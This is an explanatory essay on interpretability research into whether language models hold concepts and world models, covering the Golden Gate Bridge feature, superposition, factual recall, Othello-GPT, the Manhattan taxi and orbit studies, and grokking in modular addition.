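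A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is specific if it is inactive when the text is not about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages on which the feature was active, from 0 if the bridge was irrelevant to 3 if the feature's label clearly fitted the highlighted words. The label fitted all the passages with strong activations well. The feature also activated more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

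*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to naming a feature after its strongest examples, because the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model writes. That is a reasonable defence of the label, but it means the label describes only the top of the feature's range. They don't know what the weak activations are. These might represent a related idea or low confidence, or they might be noise from the autoencoder.

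In the last test, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered unrelated questions. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model replies that it is an AI and has none, but the altered model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, towers and cables. Beckmann and Queloz quote this answer. Anthropic briefly let the public chat with the altered model and described the demonstration in *Golden Gate Claude*.

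### Other languages, scripts and drawings

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined a whole computation rather than a single feature, asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. They activated a feature for largeness, and other features then selected a word in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in French and Chinese. An association between English words could hardly explain this result. However, replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" took about four times the normal activation strength, and the shared features were tied more directly to English output words than to French or Chinese ones.

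Others have since reported a similar division between shared and language-specific processing. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing nearer the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a shared space of meanings in the middle layers and a small set of features in the last layers that determine the output language. Changing those late features can make a model answer in another language, whatever the language of the prompt.

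This sharing across languages is incomplete. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes repeating the antonym experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment found neurons for the language, for the meaning of the word and for the scale it belongs to, such as size, but no single neuron for "opposite" in general. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma-2 2B, prompts in different languages use similar components, but the signals passing through them still group by language, and languages with similar grammar have more similar circuits. So a model may have a common state for "small" and still handle the relation between "small" and "large" somewhat differently in each language.

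Translations differ in many ways besides their words, which makes it hard to say what a shared feature has abstracted from. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, avoided this problem with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one into the other without changing a word, yet the two versions have no tokens in common. Karne measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of features active for both, divided by the number active for either. Averaged over five Gemma models, the overlap was:

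| Sentences compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Paraphrases within one script or language had an overlap of about 0.54, so changing the alphabet altered the features slightly less than changing the wording did. The effect was stronger in larger models: from the smallest to the largest, the overlap for identical sentences rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap for unrelated ones fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. Karne used only 30 sets of sentences and did not test whether the shared features affect the output. The result rules out features that merely recognise particular tokens, but the features could still reflect word associations, because a Serbian word appears near much the same words in both alphabets.

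Drawings made of text are harder for the association view to explain, because they contain no words for what they depict. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Julius Tarng and colleagues describe a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages. It also responds to the "@" signs used as eyes in a face typed in keyboard characters, and to the circles used for eyes in SVG, a format that describes a picture as a list of shapes. The researchers had removed all comments and labels from the code. The feature does not respond to an "@" alone or to a circle that comes before the outline of the face.

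The feature makes mistakes that fit this explanation. In the code for a drawing of a dog, the ears and nose partly activated features for eyes. When Tarng and colleagues moved the lines for the dog's mouth away from those for its eyes, a "mouth" feature responded most to the red collar. They compare these mistakes to people seeing faces in clouds. They also steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it copied a smiling face. Suppressing a "say smile" feature produced a frown, and suppressing it half as much produced a straight mouth. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary, like results a colleague might mention at a lab meeting.

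They also found that features that help a model produce something steered the drawings better than features that respond when it appears in the input. If that holds generally, a model's concept of a smile consists of at least two features rather than a single state, one for recognising smiles and one for making them. In models that take photographs as input, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced circuits that link visual features to related concepts and confirmed by steering and swapping that the circuits affect the output.

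### How much word associations can explain

We would expect a model that predicts text efficiently to have some internal state that correlates with the bridge. Someone who thinks models hold only word associations can therefore accept the bridge feature as a summary of how certain words occur together. The question is how much of the evidence such a summary could produce.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured this with static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. He represented a name or passage by averaging the lists for its words, ignoring their order. He then repeated several well-known probing experiments, using these averages in place of a language model's activations. In one of the original experiments, probes had predicted the coordinates of places and the years historical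 figures died. R² is the share of the variation the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| What the probe used | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| One fixed vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
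| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Word use reveals location. The vectors for the names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for western places are closer to those for American universities. The language models did better than the averaged word vectors, but mostly by assigning places to the right country and people to the right century, and richer associations might also achieve this. When Barenholtz withheld a whole continent from the probe, no method located its places more accurately than guessing their average position.

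Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, identified directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories whose writer was told never to name the emotion. This addresses a worry that Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, raises about earlier studies, that a supposed emotion circuit may only detect words like "devastated". But a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest still contains many words that often appear near "desperate". On similar stories covering twelve emotions, averaged word vectors picked the right emotion 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for random guessing.

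These results seriously weaken any argument that a successful probe is enough to show that a model holds a concept. They are less damaging to the claim that models unify different references to the same thing. The article vectors, which came closest to Llama-2, were matched to the correct place or person in advance, whereas a language model has to work out which Paris or Georgia a text means. Barenholtz acknowledges this limitation. Working out what a text refers to is most of what Beckmann and Queloz mean by conceptual understanding, so the strongest baseline does not test the disputed step.

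Features that depend on how words are arranged are also difficult to explain by fixed associations. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the name of a function in computer code if the function adds numbers. It is active on "bar" when the code defines "bar" as x + y, but not when the definition is x × y. It is also active when "bar" calls another function that does the adding, a connection that could not be detected from an average of word vectors. Another feature responds to errors in code, including division by zero and the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages. It is inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence about directions.

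### What steering adds

Barenholtz leaves steering out of his comparison because word vectors have no later layers to influence. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), steering the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. A direction that only correlated with emotion words would not have these effects.

The feature's effect on the output may still be cruder than its label suggests. If the bridge feature only raised the probability of words that often appear near "Golden Gate Bridge", setting it to ten times its maximum would still fill every answer with towers, cables and orange paint, as the real feature did. The demonstration shows that later layers respond to this direction in a way related to the bridge, but not what the feature does at its usual strength or whether the model normally relies on it to answer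 questions about the bridge.

Steering the addition feature is more informative. Claude 3 Sonnet was shown a function that multiplies two numbers and asked for its output for 1 and 2. It correctly answered 2. With the addition feature set to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. Making words about addition more likely would not by itself lead the model to 3, the correct sum of 1 and 2.

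Deleting a feature, known as ablation, is a better guide to what it does at normal strength. Templeton and colleagues tried this on the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", deleting each active feature in turn and measuring how much the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" changed. The two features with the largest effect were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, which became active only at "John feels". Features for the words "be" and "alone" were among the most active in the sentence but had less effect on the answer. This is only one short sentence, chosen as an illustration, but it shows that the same model can have both word-level and more abstract features, and here the abstract ones affected the answer more.

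### Why there is room for so many features

A layer of a language model has perhaps thousands of dimensions, but the largest autoencoder found about 12 million working features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The usual explanation for how a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions has two parts, both still hypotheses.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that features are directions in activation space. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) states it in a form that researchers can test. Take pairs of texts that differ in only one respect, such as the same sentence in English and in French. If the model represents that respect linearly, then for every pair

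activation(French) − activation(English) ≈ a · v

where v is the same direction each time and only the number a varies. Concepts that can change independently of each other should have directions roughly at right angles, given a suitable way of measuring angles. The hypothesis probably doesn't hold for everything. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how a model keeps count of the characters in a line of text, argues for combining features with a more geometric view, because *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds the count laid out along a curve.

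Superposition, the second part, explains how there can be more directions than dimensions. A plane can fit only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three at 120 degrees to each other, with a cosine of −0.5 between each pair. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, each of the other two measures as −0.5, and a layer that sets negative numbers to zero removes this error completely. If the first two are both active at strength 1, each measures as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true value.

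More dimensions allow smaller overlaps, but there is a limit. For N directions in d dimensions, a result called the Welch bound states that at least one pair must have a cosine, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

For 100,000 directions in 100 dimensions, the bound is √(99,900 / (100 × 99,999)) = √0.00999, or about 0.1, so at least one pair of lines must meet at about 84 degrees or less. The bound comes from adding up the squares of all N² dot products between the directions, including each direction with itself. In d dimensions this sum must be at least N²/d, which here is 100 million. The products of directions with themselves contribute only 100,000, so the other pairs must contribute at least 99.9 million.

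In practice, the interference that matters comes from all the active features together. If a layer has d dimensions, the feature directions are random, and k features are active at strength 1, the error in reading any other feature is typically about √(k/d). In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, 300 active features produce an error of about 0.17, which a threshold can mostly filter out. A million active features would produce an error of 10, ten times the strength of any one of them. Networks represent many features despite this interference, which Beckmann and Queloz take as a sign of how useful it is to have many. That seems right, but it applies to features of any kind, including ones that only track word use.

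Few of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet matched a single neuron. Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of the features with every neuron in the earlier layers and found no neuron with a correlation above 0.3 for 82 percent of them.

### Concepts that split and concepts with gaps

The autoencoder with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco. The one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. These were more specific than the original and pointed in similar directions. Researchers call this feature splitting. All three autoencoders were trained on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, so the number of features partly reflects the size of the autoencoder. A still larger one might well split the Golden Gate Bridge feature too.

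An autoencoder's size also determines which concepts it has features for. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them. They estimate that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require an autoencoder with about a billion working features. The model may not need a separate feature for such a concept, since it could combine others. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

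Absorption, which Beckmann and Queloz list among the known faults of sparse autoencoders, causes a feature that otherwise looks sound to miss some of the cases it should cover. It results from the penalty on feature activations, which in this example is their sum multiplied by a constant λ. Suppose the model represents the Golden Gate Bridge by adding two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for San Francisco landmarks in general and one for this bridge. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single feature pointing diagonally between the two can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the general landmark feature will then respond to Alcatraz and Coit Tower but not to the bridge.

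The model's activation for the bridge still contains the direction for San Francisco landmarks, and a probe fitted to that direction would find it. The autoencoder's features leave it out, so someone who looked only at them would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't class the bridge as a San Francisco landmark.

Human concepts have blurred edges as well. In 1978 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether things belonged to familiar categories. The participants disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether a stroke is a disease, and many changed their answers when asked again about a month later. People also make finer distinctions as they learn more. A structural engineer distinguishes kinds of bridge that most of us lump together, and we don't conclude that everyone else lacks the concept of a bridge. Blurred boundaries and splitting are therefore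 weak evidence that a model lacks concepts. An arbitrary gap would be stronger evidence if it appeared in the model's answers as well as in the autoencoder's features, because a person who knows what a San Francisco landmark is does not leave out the Golden Gate Bridge.

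## Whether models track the state of what is described

A model with features for the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco still needs a stored fact to link them. To follow a text about a game or a journey, it must also update its record of the situation as it reads. Researchers have studied how ordinary language models recall fixed facts, but much of the best-known work on changing situations uses networks that process only one kind of sequence, such as the moves of a board game.

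### Recalling a stored fact

To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to treat two words as one person. It should link basketball to Michael Jordan and to Tim Duncan, but not to somebody called Michael Duncan. One neuron in a feed-forward layer could manage this by computing

max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1)

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The result is 1 for the full name and 0 for either word alone. Whenever the neuron is active, the layer's second matrix can add a "basketball" direction to the residual stream. A real network probably shares this work among many neurons that each respond to many people. Researchers at Google DeepMind chose this very task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, to investigate how models store facts in superposition.

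*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion) recall facts, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. At the last token of the subject's name, the researchers converted the residual stream at each layer into its 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Cancelling what ten successive early feed-forward layers added at the name's last token reduced the share by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

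In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the name comes first, and later tokens cannot affect how the model processes it. The model therefore gathers facts about the company before it processes the words "is owned by". Attention heads in later layers then select the relevant fact. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 cases, the final answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the end of the prompt. Before that, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens favoured at the subject's name, so the heads did more than copy the top-ranked token. Some heads also stored links between subjects and answers in their own weights, so feed-forward layers are not the only place where models store facts.

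The model looks up facts by person or company instead of by a string of words, and it can use the same entry to answer many questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a question that requires two such facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized that answer, or it could have derived Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas.

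The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model, replacing its feed-forward neurons with 30 million features, and traced which features activated which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features. This weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, identified from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

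A stored link from the whole Dallas question to "Austin" would not produce this result, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". However, Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut to "Austin" running alongside the two-step route. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example shows that a commercial model can chain two facts internally, but not how often it does.

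### Following a game from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, the state of the board changes with every move, unlike a fixed fact such as Austin being the capital of Texas. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. In a game that opens E3, D3, C5, the disc on D4 starts out black, turns white on the second move and turns black again on the third, though neither player moves there.

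Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-block transformer on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received no rules and no pictures of the board. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move, and the tokens did not encode that C4 is next to C5. In new games, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

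To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5. Othello has four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The new copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time. Li and colleagues point out that some of the same boards may have come up through other openings, but the training data consisted only of lists of moves, so the new copy could not have memorised the games that open with C5.

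The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20.4 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7 percent on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can detect combinations of numbers that a linear probe cannot, got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, or about one square per board. The same kind of probe got over 25 percent wrong on an untrained network, so most of the work of computing the board from the moves must have happened in the trained network rather than in the probe.

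Finally, they edited the network's representation of the board by adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed, say from white to black on E6, and let the network continue. It predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that position. The researchers had to repeat the edit in several layers, because when they edited only one, the next layer partly restored the original disc.

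Beckmann and Queloz retell Li's comparison. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and begins to call legal moves itself. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out in the pattern of their board. They rearrange a few, and the crow's next call is legal only in the new arrangement.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes suggested that the network stored the board in a tangled form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier probes had used the wrong categories. Othello-GPT predicts Black's moves and White's moves in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Write owner = +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's, and turn = +1 if Black is about to move and −1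 if White is. With black as +1 and white as −1,

colour = owner × turn

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of owner and turn has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A linear probe therefore can't reliably read colour from a network that stores owner and turn separately, even though each is easy to read on its own. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" got up to 99.6 percent of squares right, while linear probes for black and white reached about 75 percent. Representing squares as "mine" and "yours" is also simpler, because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players.

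The new directions made editing simpler. To change a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for that square to the residual stream. Both teams scored an edit by taking the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counting the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out.

| Edit to the internal board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
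|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: edits after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, some with about 7 billion weights. After training on the full set of synthetic games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello.

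Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's. After the transformation, the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that different models converge on similar representations of the board. But the models compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves roughly 15 to 38 percent of the time, so they could resemble each other because they rely on the same incomplete cues. Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the activations to test this.

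### How the network works out the board

Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT has a record of the board and uses it, but they don't show how the network computes that record. It seems to add up many local rules. Mitchell's example, the A4 rule, comes from *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by student researchers. The rule marks B4 and C4 as the opponent's even if one of them belongs to the player about to move. In such cases the network needs more layers to reach the right answer, but it usually gets there because other rules outweigh the faulty one.

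The step from board to legal moves is similar. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The students found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Deleting one from the middle layers typically lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5 percent, which suggests that no single neuron matters much. Other neurons respond to how far the game has gone, regardless of where the discs are. This is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early on. The students could not rule out that the network also contains one compact procedure.

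A reader who commented on the report doubts that a transformer of this size could track the board much more systematically. People update the board one move at a time, using the previous board. Suppose Othello-GPT did the same, and the board after move 10 was complete at layer 5. The board after move 11 would then be complete at layer 6 at the earliest, and the one after that at layer 7, so the network would run out of layers long before the game ended. It therefore has to compute each board more or less afresh from the list of moves. A chat model that writes out the position after every move avoids this limit, because its output is fed back in at the first layer.

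Probes can recover much of the board after very little computation. The "mine" and "yours" probes of Nanda and colleagues classified 90.9 percent of squares correctly after the first block, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such probes succeed even on a version of Othello-GPT with a single block. One block cannot replay a game, so these results fit the idea that the model makes many quick local estimates.

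The network's record of the board becomes less reliable late in the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board first appeared, and their probes became less accurate. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler cue such as "empty and surrounded by one player's discs" may be enough. The network still uses the board to some extent, since edits to the record after move 30 changed its predictions as expected. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use several circuits, or may make an early guess and refine it later using the board. They could not determine whether shortcuts made the late record less reliable or developed because the record was unreliable.

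### The jet-stream objection

Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection, which they credit to an anonymous reviewer, that being able to decode the board from Othello-GPT's activations need not mean that the model understands anything about the board. A climate model calculates wind, temperature and pressure at many points around the globe. None of its variables represents a jet stream, but a meteorologist can find jet streams in its output, and so could a trained classifier. Yet nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz give three replies.

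The first reply is that the network encodes the board linearly. A weighted sum of its activations is enough to read each square, in categories that suit the game, whereas a deep network could have stored the board in a form that only a complicated decoder could recover. The linear form makes the information easy for later layers to use. But a weighted sum of a climate model's variables, such as the average wind speed along a band at the right altitude, is also a reasonable measure of a jet stream. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. If a neuron's value were the square of the distance between two objects, we could call it a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

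The second reply is that the internal arrangement mirrors the board, whereas a conventional program could store neighbouring squares at unrelated memory addresses. Beckmann and Queloz took the directions that the linear probes had found for each square and flattened them into two dimensions. The directions for adjacent squares ended up next to each other, and the rows and columns formed a recognisable grid. Similarly, in two of Yuan and Søgaard's models, the square whose token embedding was closest to that of the predicted move was a neighbour on the board.

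Li and colleagues had made a similar plot, along with one for an untrained network with random weights, which also showed a jumbled but recognisable version of the grid. Neighbouring squares tend to fill up at similar times and change colour together, so probes that learn to predict them may have similar directions whatever the network has learned. Some of the grid may therefore come from the game and the probing method. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this, and add that they did not test whether the network uses the spatial arrangement. Their grid was clearer than the one from the random network, which is some evidence that training contributed to it, but this is the weakest of the three replies.

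The third reply uses the edits as evidence of causal efficacy. Changing one disc in the internal board changes the predicted moves as the rules of Othello require, even for board positions outside the training data. Editing a pattern that an observer had merely read into the activations would not have this effect. Of the three replies, this one gives the strongest evidence that the network itself uses the board.

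Evidence from editing does not entirely separate Othello-GPT from the climate model, because altering the winds in a simulated jet stream would also change the course of the simulated storms. Perhaps we should accept that a climate model does contain a model of the jet stream. The objection would then be about whether containing such a model amounts to understanding, which further edits could not settle. Beckmann and Queloz can point to one difference, which depends on the account of function they rely on elsewhere. Training preserved the directions for "mine" and "yours" because they helped predict legal moves, whereas the jet stream in a climate model is a by-product of equations about air.

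They also argue that Othello-GPT treats the board as a connected system. Li and colleagues measured how much each square's state influenced the network's top-ranked move. In the network trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal mattered much. In a version trained on about 110,000 championship games, distant squares mattered too, as they do to expert players. This wider influence may reflect strategy, but it might partly come from a less accurate record of the board. This version's top-ranked move was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, and non-linear probes got at least 9.4 percent of its squares wrong.

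Beckmann and Queloz call Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the list of moves is enough to work out the position. A news story or a conversation, however, leaves most of the relevant facts unstated.

### Good routes and a bad map

The Othello researchers looked for a record of the situation and found one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) started with networks whose predictions were excellent and tested whether those predictions fitted any coherent picture of the world. The study took public records of where Manhattan taxi rides began and ended, and turned the rides into sequences of steps through the real street network. It made three sets of sequences, using shortest paths, shortest paths with some noise, and random walks, and trained transformers with the GPT-2 design on each. The best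 network for shortest paths had 89.3 million weights, and the best for the other two sets had 1.5 billion.

The networks could find valid routes between two intersections, and usually the shortest one. The researchers then reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied. None looked much like Manhattan, and the maps included connections that no real street could make. The networks also performed poorly when they had to take detours, whereas a driver with an accurate map could plan a new route from wherever the detour led.

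High accuracy can hide a defect like this because most test routes resemble the training routes. Suppose a network chooses a valid turn 99.9 percent of the time in familiar situations and 50 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones. If one turn in a thousand is unfamiliar, its overall accuracy is 0.999 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 99.85 percent. Forcing the network off its route makes unfamiliar situations common, which lowers its accuracy towards 50 percent.

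The training data may explain part of the difference. Othello-GPT learned from random moves, which lead to many kinds of odd positions, while taxis on shortest paths rarely approach an intersection from an unusual direction. But the networks trained on random walks also implied a poor map, so a narrow choice of routes cannot be the whole explanation.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* uses a case from the history of science. Johannes Kepler could describe the orbits of the planets accurately before anyone knew what kept them in orbit. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a force that acts between any two bodies:

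F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a transformer on sequences of planetary positions, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets in cases it had not trained on. To test whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they trained it further on new tasks and examined how it generalised from the new examples. In Newtonian mechanics, a few quantities, such as the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies, determine how the bodies will move. A network that had organised its knowledge around these quantities should treat two situations alike when the quantities match, but this network showed little tendency to do so.

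The researchers then trained the network to predict the force on a planet and found the formula that best described its answers. The formula made no physical sense, and it changed depending on which part of the data they examined. They concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of a compact world model. The changing formula is the most damaging result because it shows that the network had no single law. A network with one wrong law might still have grasped that one law governs all the cases.

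The test is limited because nothing in the original training required the network to represent force, since a planet's recent positions are enough to extrapolate its path. The network might therefore track a planet's motion quite well without representing anything from which the force could be derived. In that case, it would still have learned more than a set of memorised orbits. To find out, researchers could look for position and velocity in its activations and edit them, as others did with the Othello board.

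### What having a world model has to mean

The Othello results and the results on taxis and orbits can all be correct if having a world model is a matter of degree. One way to make this precise is to compare histories, meaning the moves, turns or positions so far. A network with a complete world model would satisfy two conditions for every pair of histories:

- if they lead to the same situation, the network treats them alike from then on;
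- if they lead to situations that differ in what can happen next, the network distinguishes them.

In Othello, different orders of moves can produce the same board with the same player to move, and the legal next moves are then the same. In Manhattan, two routes to the same corner leave a driver with the same streets ahead. No network in these studies meets both conditions perfectly, and people would not meet them either, even for a city they know well. A claim that a network has a world model is therefore informative only if it specifies which aspects of the situation the network tracks, in which cases, and for which tasks.

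Othello-GPT tracks who owns each disc, accurately through most of a game and less so near the end, and uses this to predict legal moves. This refutes the claim that training on sequences can produce only statistics about which token follows which. It is also compatible with the bag of heuristics, because the heuristics describe how the network computes the board and the edits show how it uses the result. The taxi networks had learned enough for ordinary trips, but not a usable map of Manhattan. Their failure refutes a different claim, that a network which predicts a process very well must have recovered the structure behind it.

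These networks learned a single kind of sequence from scratch, so neither their successes nor their failures apply directly to a chat model trained on millions of descriptions of Manhattan and many explanations of Newton's law. The Dallas experiment used a chat model, but it tested fixed facts. To show that such a model tracks a changing situation, researchers would need to edit its internal representation of a story, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board. In a story where Anna carries a key from the kitchen to the garden, they would change the key's location in the activations and then ask where the key is, whether someone in the kitchen could pick it up, and what Anna would have to do to unlock the front door. The taxi results suggest that the test should also include stories with unusual events.

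On the scale that Mitchell borrows from Andreas, the orbit network is almost literally an orrery, because it can predict where the planets will be but has no consistent law of force.

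## Whether models learn rules or memorise cases

The orbit network did not learn a single rule. Whether a network can learn one is easier to test on a task where one rule covers every case and the cases are few enough to list. Addition on a dial with 113 positions, the earlier example of principled understanding, is such a task. The positions run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13.

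In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-block transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network received two numbers and an equals sign as tokens and had to predict the answer. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55. The network had about 226,000 weights, more than enough to store the training sums one by one.

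### Grokking

After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised the training sums but still got most sums it hadn't seen wrong. Its performance seemed not to change for thousands more passes. Then, at around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

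Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. Its scores for the possible answers are made up of waves that repeat as the numbers go round the dial, and only five wave frequencies matter. They then tested the network at earlier stages of training. To see how well the general method worked alone, they kept only the five frequencies in the output. To see how much the network relied on memorised answers, they removed only those five and measured the loss on the training sums. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so losing five should hardly affect them.

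| Phase | Passes | Loss with only the five frequencies | Loss on training sums without them | Performance of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Training sums right, unseen sums mostly wrong |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Unseen sums become right |

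The general circuit therefore formed long before the network's answers improved. In between, the remains of the network's memorised answers interfered with the circuit on unseen sums. Someone who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised, although most of the general circuit had already formed.

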